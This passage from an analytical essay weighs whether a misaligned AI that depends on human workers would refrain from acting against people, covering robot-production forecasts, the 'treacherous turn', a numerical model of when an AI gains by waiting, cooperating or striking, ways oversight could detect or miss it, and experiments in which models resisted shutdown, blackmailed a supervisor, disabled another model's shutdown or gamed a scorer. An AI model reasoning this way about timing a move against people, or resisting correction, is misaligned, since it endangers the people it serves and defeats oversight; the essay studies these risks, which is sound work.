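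If annual humanoid shipments started at 50,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, the cumulative total would pass 10 million in 2033 and 100 million in 2036, the end of Cotra's ten years. Growth may well be slower. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another firm's forecast of about 60,000 in 2026 and half a million a year by 2030, or growth of about 70 per cent a year. If that rate continued, the total would pass 10 million in 2034 and 100 million in 2039.

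Factories could probably double humanoid robot production every year for some years if there were enough demand. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that the tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Present supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if every suitable reducer went into them. Production that doubled annually from 50,000 in 2026 would exceed that in 2030, but reducer factories are also expanding.

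Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They estimate that assembling 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and no more than 120,000 workers.

Their estimates assume that humans manage and staff the factories, and mostly leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up production. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* quotes the co-founder of a robotics lab who expects that, in less than two years, a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. Even if he is right, that robot would still depend on people for nearly all the parts it assembles, including gears, motors and chips.

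### What would change their minds?

Both forecasters named signs to watch over the next two or three years. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Counterpoint expects humanoid shipments to roughly triple from 2025 to 2026, which counts against his forecast by that test.

But most of these robots aren't replacing workers. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that over 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics. The firm cited by WAM says more than 70 per cent went to industrial and commercial uses, perhaps because it counts robots that greet or entertain customers as commercial.

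Most of the third-quarter growth came from robots that serve or guide visitors in places like theme parks and shops, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Factory and warehouse robots were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times found that government purchases and subsidies were supporting the industry. So the rise in shipments would be stronger evidence against Lee if factories were buying the robots because they saved money.

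Lee also said he would watch cost and repair. Prices are falling fast. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, one of the largest makers, fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (roughly $23,000). There is much less public information about repairs. Chip.pl notes that Xiaomi has not disclosed how often its nut-feeding robot needed servicing. Lee's forecast depends heavily on how often robots need repair, which a 98 per cent success rate does not measure.

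Cotra wanted to see a graph of improving robot hands. The Hindustan Times article claims that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, but adds that it is much harder to make a robot that can repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years. The Walker S2 still needed a person to change its hands between tasks.

Cotra also said that a standstill in general-purpose robotics would make her expect the robot route to take longer, but there has been no standstill. OpenAI's language model Astra, which nobody designed for physical work, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. But trainers at a centre in southern China told Reuters that even an experienced person might need 50 attempts to get one usable movement from a humanoid. Industry executives and researchers said the robots had excellent hardware but too little intelligence. That supports Cotra's view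 of what is holding robots back, and if she is also right that AI will keep improving quickly, it supports her dates.

The last sign on Cotra's list is automation in the industries that keep AI running. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, plans to use its robots for semiconductor packaging and testing, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Its first factory workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies took one or two weeks. If other jobs went as quickly, robots could spread through a factory fast once they had learned the work. But packaging and testing come after the hardest stages of chipmaking, and people still repair the machines that print the circuits.

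## Would an AI that still needs people wait before acting against them?

An AI that would break down without people has a reason to keep them alive, but only while it needs them. The main reply to the self-destruction objection is that a misaligned AI could cooperate at first, help people automate power stations and chip factories, and turn against them once machines could do the work.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and starts to reshape the world to suit its final goals. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains the change as crossing a threshold. The AI gets more of what it wants by trading with others until it can take what it wants by force and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Needing human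 labour adds another threshold, since an AI might be strong enough to defeat people and still be unable to run without them.

An AI could turn on people without having deceived them. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first its best method is to give useful answers and earn money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make him happier. It has found a better way to reach the same goal, and it may never have hidden anything. Similarly, an AI might employ engineers for years because they were the best way to keep its chips running, then stop when robots became better at it.

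### Does cooperation tell people anything?

A defender of the objection can say that even an AI that wanted to be rid of people would do best by working with them. For example, it could ask for help to build self-copying machines on the Moon or Mars, and then leave the Earth alone. But a dangerous AI could make the same offer. It will cooperate if that is useful to it, and at each step it will check whether it can manage without people yet.

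Good behaviour during this period is therefore weak evidence that an AI is harmless. Suppose people think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI is waiting to turn on them. A harmless AI always behaves well, and a waiting one has a 90 per cent chance of going undetected for ten years. After ten years of good behaviour, the chance that the AI is waiting falls only to about 18 per cent. If a waiting AI had just a 10 per cent chance of going undetected for that long, the figure would fall to about 2 per cent.

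Some people argue against Bostrom's story on the grounds that today's language models are plainly not biding their time. This is evidence against the story for systems that would be bad at keeping up a pretence, but much weaker evidence about a later system that is good at it. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that people can safely test only an AI that does not think it has a realistic option of killing everyone, but the AI they most need to have tested is one that thinks it does.

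The defender can also point out that other AIs will appear while an AI waits. Some might protect people, either because they care about them or because they still need them. But more AIs make people safer only if enough of them have a reason to object to harming people, and AIs with different goals can also make deals with each other. In AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, the leading American and Chinese AIs agree to support each other's interests against humans.

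### A simple model of the choice

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what might happen to the AI in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that the AI wins and survives if it acts against people now, and *P* the chance if it waits until it is ready. Let *q* be the chance that people stop or replace it while it waits. (The earlier comparison used *q* for the AI's chance of surviving if it left people alive.) Let *c* be the value to the AI's goals of cooperating permanently, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure 0.

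Acting now is then worth *p*, and waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*P*, because the AI has to get through the wait and then succeed. It waits if (1 − *q*)*P* is greater than both *p* and *c*.

If *p* = 0.02, *P* = 0.9, *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, more than either alternative, so the AI waits. If people are almost certain to replace the AI (*q* = 0.99) and it has nothing to gain from cooperating (*c* = 0), waiting is worth only 0.009. Acting now is worth 0.02, so the AI acts now even though it has a 98% chance of failing.

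The table keeps *p* at 0.02 and *P* at 0.9.

| Chance of being stopped (*q*) | Value of cooperating for good (*c*) | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.63 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | Cooperate for good |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.009 | Cooperate for good |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.009 | Act now |

The last two rows differ only in what the AI can expect from cooperation. Even a value of 0.03 for cooperation would stop it gambling. So people might make a desperate AI safer by offering it some of what it wants, if they could find out what that was and the AI had reason to believe them.

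An AI that expects people to replace it will often have little to gain from cooperating. But Bostrom suggests that an AI might not care whether it survived if it expected its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. This could matter a lot, because companies release new models every few months and hardly any single model could wait ten years. In AI 2027, a misaligned system called Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals.

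The length of the wait also matters. Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance of stopping the AI each year. With *P* still at 0.9, waiting ten years is worth about 0.31 and waiting fifty years about 0.005. Cotra's central forecast puts self-sufficient AI roughly ten years away, and Lee's puts it roughly fifty years away. With *c* at 0.2, the AI would wait under Cotra's forecast and cooperate permanently under Lee's. With *c* at zero and *p* still at 0.02, it would act now under Lee's forecast. But an AI fifty years from self-sufficiency would have almost no chance of surviving everyone's death, so *p* would be that high only if acting meant seizing control and keeping human workers alive.

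The model leaves out partial successes and rivals who might act first. Its AI chooses only once, whereas a real one could reconsider every day and watch whether its chances were improving. The model also treats killing everyone and taking control as the same act, although an AI that needs people has far more reason to take control. Finally, it assumes the AI knows the numbers. An AI that overestimated *p* might act too early and fail, which would give people a warning that a better-informed AI would not.

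### Could people see it coming?

In a post for AI Impacts, Heninger responds to the idea that an AI would wait until it was ready. He argues that the AI would need to test whether it could run its supply chain, and that people would detect this much more easily than deception. They might be unable to tell whether a superintelligent AI was lying about its goals, but they could surely tell whether it was making semiconductors or maintaining its own electricity grid. He accepts that people might ask an AI to show that it could recreate itself, for example by designing spacecraft that build copies of themselves, but thinks the danger of such a request would be obvious.

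*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), examines three arguments, including a "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument." Heninger's point is one way to support such an argument, because it identifies something physical people could look for. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* makes a similar case about electricity. The most advanced AI needs a lot of it, delivered through substations and transformers that are hard to hide and often require permits. People could monitor that supply and, if necessary, interrupt it.

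This works well against an AI that tries to build its own industry in secret, but much less well against one that lets companies build it. The photograph at the head of Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, shows humanoid robots at a centre in Shaoxing, China, in September 2025, following technicians to learn their skills. AgiBot plans to use its robots in semiconductor packaging. Nobody is hiding this, because the companies expect to make money from it. An AI waiting for independence could learn from their results, and people who saw a factory running with fewer workers would have no particular reason to suspect the AI.

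Heninger could reply that companies test the wrong thing, because they check whether their own factories can run with fewer people, while an AI considering extinction needs to know whether the whole chain can run with none. Suppose the chain has 50 stages and the AI is 99 per cent sure that it can run each one alone. If the risks are independent, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of running all 50. At 99.9 per cent per stage, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. The most convincing test would be to send everybody home for a year, which the AI couldn't do without people noticing.

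So ordinary automation could bring an AI close to self-sufficiency and still leave it unsure whether it could manage without people. This uncertainty would be a reason to wait longer, but it would shrink as companies removed people from more of the stages.

People would also have to act on what they noticed. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against its developers, and someone leaks their memo to the press. The committee in charge still votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A real committee might decide differently, but it could easily face the same pressure. The pressure to carry on would be even greater if the visible sign of danger were a profitable automated factory.

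### Running the world with human workers

An AI might take control long before it could do without people. Human rulers have always depended on farmers, builders and soldiers, yet many have had almost complete power over them.

AI 2027 describes how an AI might wait while it still needs people. By late 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it works through the existing government instead. It gives officials excellent advice and trades favours, and it breaks the rules only when it is very sure nobody will catch it. In 2028, it runs special economic zones where humans build factories for high pay, and it directs them in detail through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Its designs are far ahead of anything people could produce, so its instructions are useful to them too.

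In this story, the workers don't have to accept an AI as their ruler, or even know that they have one. This weakens Heninger's doubt about persuading so many skilled people. A technician who services chip-printing machines is already paid to do it and would only need to keep coming to work. The AI would have to win over the much smaller number of people who could order a shutdown, or stop those people from working together.

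Workers would still have some power, because they could strike or sabotage the equipment if they found out what the AI was doing. But the grid that supplies data centres also supplies hospitals and water pumps, so shutting it down would hurt people badly. Cutting off one data centre would be easier, but an AI with copies elsewhere could survive that. The more work people handed over to the AI, the more they would lose by switching it off.

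This kind of control could be fragile for years, especially if it depended on a secret, but the self-destruction objection does not rule it out.

### Where the extinction scenarios put self-sufficiency

*AI 2027* largely accepts the objection for an AI that still needs people. In the ending where humans go extinct, they lose their last plausible chance of control around the end of 2027, but the AI does not kill them until mid-2030. In between, it builds a robot economy. It waits "unusually long" by human standards because each further gain in power makes success more certain, and it acts once the robots have run out of room and people are in the way. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, puts the earliest date for a misaligned AI to move against humans at about 2030, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

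He also described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that he expected things to go more slowly about four times in five. Robot production is one thing that might go more slowly. By the end of 2028, the factories in the story make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is above the range that Denain and Rivière thought plausible for humanoids even two years later, though they assumed human managers, while the story has a superintelligence in charge and robots of many kinds. If those differences mattered less than the story supposes, the AI would need people for longer and would rule over them for longer.

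In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by contrast, an AI called Sable does enormous harm while it still needs people. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the story includes a global pandemic in several waves. Many people die, but most survive at first, and the shortage of workers leads them to hand more of the economy to AI and robots. Sable can't manage without people until later. An AI that followed this plan might not need everyone, but it would have to judge how many deaths its supply chain could withstand, which is a serious gamble because so little is known about that limit.

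Yudkowsky's line about everybody on Earth suddenly falling over dead comes from an essay in which he says that a sufficiently capable AI would not find it difficult to reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". He is assuming an AI that already has those capabilities or is about to get them. Heninger took the line as a picture of an AI destroying itself, but he and Yudkowsky can therefore agree that an AI without those capabilities would be foolish to kill everyone.

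Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how quickly and quietly an AI could become independent of people. Yudkowsky imagines microscopic machines that would need very little human help to get started. Critics reply that even these machines would have to grow into something that could replace the power supply and the computers, and that people would notice and fight back while it was still small. If the machines multiplied fast enough, people might not have time to respond. Nobody has built such machines, so there is little evidence about how fast they would multiply. Independence through ordinary robots and factories would take years and happen in full view.

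### What RAND found

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of AI and extinction in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as success.

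The team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, but communities that isolated themselves would be a major obstacle to that. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, though a deliberate industrial effort to heat the planet might not.

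According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- an objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

Without all four capabilities, the attempt would fail. Vermeer thinks extinction would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident in any of the scenarios his team studied. But he accepts that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes shutting down AI development and recommends measures that would help anyway, such as reducing nuclear arsenals and watching for pandemics. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that an AI could still cause considerable devastation short of extinction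 if it had access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

The last item on the list supports the self-destruction objection. Vermeer's reason for including it is that the first attack would not kill everyone, so the AI would have to keep running while society collapsed in order to kill the survivors. An AI that ran out of electricity after two weeks could not do that. The podcast guest who expected AI to die out before humans made a similar argument.

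The first item is more doubtful. An AI could cause extinction without aiming to if its industry made the planet too hot for people. The three scenarios do not include a machine economy that grows many times larger than the human one, so the study's finding that extinction could not happen by accident does not cover that case.

Critics who work on existential risk objected that the study gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. More importantly, they argued that it examines the wrong stage. People who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI could take control similarly, with limited force or none. It could then bring about extinction by any means and over any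 length of time.

The percentage is misleading, because German troops had already been fighting in the country for four days and Germany was threatening to bomb other cities. But the main point is right, and it matters a great deal for Vermeer's list. An AI in secure control would not have to hide for long, and isolated communities that might survive a sudden pandemic would be in much more danger from a ruler with decades to find them. The AI would still have to be able to manage without people before it killed the last of them, but it could have people build the robots it needed.

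The reply assumes that people who had lost control could not get it back. Germany's occupation of the Netherlands gives some idea of how much power a workforce has in that position. Dutch railway workers ran the trains for more than four years before about 30,000 of them went on strike in September 1944, at the request of their government in exile. The Germans brought in their own crews and kept the military trains moving, while the western cities lost much of their food supply and some 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. An AI that had no robots to replace striking power station workers would have to negotiate with them.

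## Do AI systems try to keep themselves running?

The self-destruction objection applies only to an AI that acts to keep itself running. Since 2025, researchers have tested for this behaviour by telling language models that someone is about to switch them off. Some models stopped, but others kept working, tampered with the shutdown mechanism or tried to blackmail the person responsible. Researchers use the term "shutdown resistance" for behaviour that prevents or delays an AI system's shutdown.

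A model could resist for at least four reasons, and each predicts something different about when the resistance will stop.

| Possible reason | When resistance should stop |
|---|---|
| Staying on is a means to finish a task | When the task is over, or the user says that stopping matters more |
| Training has produced a preference for continuing | Only when something the model prefers even more outweighs it |
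| The model is imitating human writing, which is full of characters who fight to live | When the situation no longer resembles such a story |
| The test's wording is unclear or suggestive | When researchers reword the test |

These reasons can combine. For instance, a model might have learned from fiction that threatened characters fight back, and act that way only when a test's wording puts it in the role of such a character.

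### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Of the thirteen leading models whose results Thorstad reports, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

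In those runs, the models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept shutdown. When Palisade told them to allow it, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its resistance to 2 per cent.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure, reporting that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent after Palisade made the instruction stricter. Palisade tested the instruction both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to a model. The earlier figure and this one probably come from these different positions. If so, the instruction's position greatly affected whether Grok 4 followed it.

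Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test at Google DeepMind to find out why models resist shutdown (*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, 2025). They ran 1,000 episodes of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the model learned about the shutdown | Complied at once |
|---|---:|
| Nothing until the warning arrived | 7% |
| It should allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| Allowing it took priority over all other instructions | 100% |
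| The same, and a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Nothing until it had finished the maths problems | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 episodes each.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The 7 per cent in the first row therefore doesn't mean that Gemini committed sabotage in the other 93 per cent of episodes. Often it just tried to hand in its answers early or save its work.

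The last row is good evidence that the models were trying to finish the task. A model that had completed its problems still faced shutdown, but the shutdown no longer interfered with its task. The fourth row is evidence against a strong preference for survival, because a model with one should have resisted being wiped. A weak or rare preference could still have gone unnoticed. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

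The wording also mattered. In a third of the episodes where Gemini did not comply with the first version, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Gemini failed to comply far less often with the second version, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89 per cent of those episodes. One reader thought this was a poor excuse, because a person told to take a maths quiz and let anyone who came in take their pen wouldn't hide the pen. The reply was that an escape room is a closer comparison. If a voice there announced that picking up the key would end the game early, a player might well assume that getting round this was the real challenge.

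Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to complete the task, and say they never claimed to have found a general survival motive. The two groups differ on how reliably a clear instruction works. Palisade's clarified instructions did not remove all resistance. In the DeepMind researchers' own test, they also worked less well than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's instructions.

A critic of the DeepMind post argued that people should worry about the motive to finish a task, because instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an AI valuing survival for its own sake. The DeepMind side answered that a goal from the user's instructions is much less dangerous than one the model brings to every conversation, because the user can also tell the model that allowing shutdown always takes priority.

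The critic is right that the source of the motive matters little for premise 5. An AI that needed ten years of electricity to finish someone's project would have a reason to protect the power supply for that long. But the DeepMind reply shows that one sentence can override this motive in current models.

### Blackmail without a task to protect

Finishing a task is a less convincing explanation for the results of *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study. In its best-known scenario, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

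*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic tested 16 major models in crises of this kind and found self-preserving behaviour. It adds that the scenario gave the models only one way to protect their goals, a harmful one. A model might choose it because it looked like the solution to the problem, much as Gemini looked for a way round the shutdown in the maths test.

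Anthropic also ran a version with no explicit goal for the model to protect. According to the emails, the model's replacement would have the same priorities and simply perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from the study that a reader quoted in reply to Rajamanoharan and Nanda. Some models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, and some just asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic thought the likely causes were a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

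Explicit warnings did not stop the blackmail either. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post, nevertheless argues that conflicting instructions explain most of it. That explanation is harder to accept for the version without a goal, where the only obvious conflict was the threat of replacement. This version is better evidence for a trained preference or for imitation, but it doesn't show which. The scenario resembles a thriller, with a secret affair, a deadline and an employee with compromising emails, and a model trained on many thrillers could continue the story without preferring any particular outcome.

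Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, covering models up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality of the evidence and does not directly measure how likely the behaviour is. They based this rating on two studies, both of which put the model in a sudden, obvious crisis. Neither tested for slower kinds of self-preservation, such as gathering resources or hiding abilities from people. This is a serious gap for premise 5, which concerns an AI that foresees its power supply failing weeks or months after it acts.

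More recent results differ on how much the wording of such tests matters. A Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The team added that businesses hardly ever use such emphasis in real prompts.

But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language in their 2026 experiments, and some of their models protected other AI systems. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the researchers had supplied a history of friendly cooperation between the two. The model was not protecting itself, and an AI aiming only to keep itself running would have had no obvious reason to act this way. Gemini could have been following a pattern from human writing,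 in which colleagues stand up for each other.

### A world where agents can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested whether models try to survive when nobody gives them a goal. They put eight models into a simple simulated grid where agents use up energy and die when they run out. The agents could look for energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

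In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with very little energy and no more to find. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

These percentages probably come from only six trials per condition, so 83 per cent would mean five trials out of six. They are all multiples of one sixth, and the variation in the sharing figures also fits six trials. When Masumori and Ikegami told the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 per cent, which would be one trial in six. If the added sentence had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time.

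Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when told about the game because its aggression under the standard instructions reflected a real survival instinct. But GPT-4o may simply respond strongly to wording. The standard instructions listed attacking and killing among the available actions, warned agents that they could die, and asked them to describe their thoughts and feelings. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either wording, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking altogether when told about the game.

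In a second experiment, agents were instructed to fetch treasure that lay beyond a lethal patch of poison. Four models, including GPT-4o, complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. But those three advanced only about half as far as most models did on a safe path, which suggests that the poison usually killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that expected to die on the way had a reason to stay out even if the treasure was all it cared about.

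Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most informative case. It killed another agent in half the starvation trials, apparently to live a little longer, but it walked into the poison every time it had an errand. This behavior is hard to explain by a stable preference for survival, and easier if the model was doing what seemed to fit each situation.

Masumori and Ikegami explain their results as imitation. People often write about getting food, avoiding danger and competing with rivals, and a model that learns to predict such writing could pick up the habits it describes. This fits the varied results, since human writing includes both people who kill for food and people who share their last meal. But the experiment did not compare models trained on different kinds of writing, so it doesn't test the explanation directly.

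### Can training produce the preference?

Companies train a language model on a huge amount of text and then adjust its behaviour, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that, on questionnaires, models given more of this reward-based training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites this result but warns that such answers, like picking "keep" over "stop" in a test, don't by themselves show that a model has a motive to survive.

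Researchers can also train this behaviour deliberately. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on short examples that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. In one example, the answer to "Are you alive?" was that the model was not biologically alive, but that a shutdown would lose its accumulated context and unfinished work. The trained model later played a help-desk assistant at a university that was moving its accounts to a new system. It argued for its own continuation clearly enough to score 8 out of 10 for self-preserving behaviour, though it did not refuse orders or deceive anyone.

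This shows that training can create a preference, and that a company could do so by accident if its training examples contained enough of this kind of talk. It is not evidence that ordinary training does so.

A better test for existing models would remove the unfinished task and compare how a model treats itself with how it treats others. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes such a test, designed the same year by Migliarini and colleagues. A model decides whether to replace an old piece of software with a new one, after being told either that it is the old software or that it is the proposed replacement. If it invents drawbacks of switching in the first role and dismisses the same drawbacks in the second, it is favouring itself. The researchers report finding this bias. A general dislike of software upgrades can't explain it, because that would show up in both roles. But the model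 could be imitating people, who also tend to find good reasons for keeping their own jobs.

### Interrupting ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments so far, tested how seven models responded when a request to stop was inserted at various points in recordings of AI agents doing programming work. The models could use a tool to check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on software repairs, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench (a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands), and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers.

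Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or database the agent was reading. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
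| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned shutdown requests but none of the ones it could check. It was more likely being cautious about unsigned orders than resisting shutdown. That caution is useful when attackers can hide fake orders in the files an agent reads. Gemini almost always stopped when it should, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests.

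Of the six versions of the request, models least often ignored the one saying that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This was true in all three kinds of work. It fits the idea that models carry on in order to finish, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. If they were protecting themselves, they should have ignored the message to "terminate this instance immediately" most often in every kind of work. They did on Terminal-Bench, by a small margin, but in the sessions with developers they most often ignored a plain request to stop working.

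Biyani and colleagues also used a language model to sort the reasons that models gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, the models called the request suspicious in 39 per cent of these responses, put the task first in 22 per cent and claimed that the work was nearly done in 5 per cent. They gave no reason in about a quarter. Some of the failures were mistakes. In 18.5 per cent of the failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but then chose the action for postponing the shutdown.

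A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour. The experiment also measured only how models react once a request arrives, so a model that manipulated its operator into never asking would have got a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tested only goals from the user's instructions, so a hidden goal left over from training might lead to more resistance. Manipulation of the operator and hidden goals are the cases that matter most to the extinction argument.

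### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. They ran on several models, mainly an unreleased one that OpenAI called highly persistent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Ajeya Cotra, who made the ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI, was one of the investigators.

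OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which were mistakenly impossible to complete. Agents that should have been isolated began sharing ideas for tricking the automatic scorer into passing them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It did not describe escaping shutdown as a main motive.

Some agents acted against their own survival. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chance of passing, and some crashed or ended their own runs while sending useful information to the others. METR describes a general inclination to help their "peers". *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a forum post, argues that many were instead following instructions under pressure from other agents, who sought out recruits with little left to lose. It accepts that METR's report contains examples of both.

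None of this shows that the agents would have accepted the permanent end of the model they ran on, because the same model can start again in another run. But the incident does show that AI systems can do serious damage without any sign of a wish to survive. It also shows the limits of tests that measure only whether a model stops when asked. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI used in these exercises, ignored at most 0.3 per cent of the shutdown requests that it could check in Biyani and colleagues' experiment.

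### Does premise 5 hold?

Current systems do not consistently act to keep themselves running. Whether they resist shutdown depends on how an instruction is worded, whether they have a task and which roles a test assigns. Anthropic's blackmail result and the role-swap test are the best evidence that some models have a preference of their own for staying in operation, but imitation could explain both.

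The experiments also measure much less than premise 5 requires. Stopping one session leaves the model's files intact and thousands of copies running. The self-destruction objection assumes an AI that cares whether power stations and chip factories will still be working years from now, and no experiment has tested whether AI systems care about this.

There is much better evidence that models try to finish tasks they have started. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) likewise attributes self-preservation to the pursuit of goals rather than to a survival instinct. Such a motive would support premise 5 only while the task lasted.

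If AI systems take on much longer tasks, a motive to keep running could strengthen both the objection and the extinction argument. The AI would have more to lose from killing the people who maintain it and from letting them switch it off.

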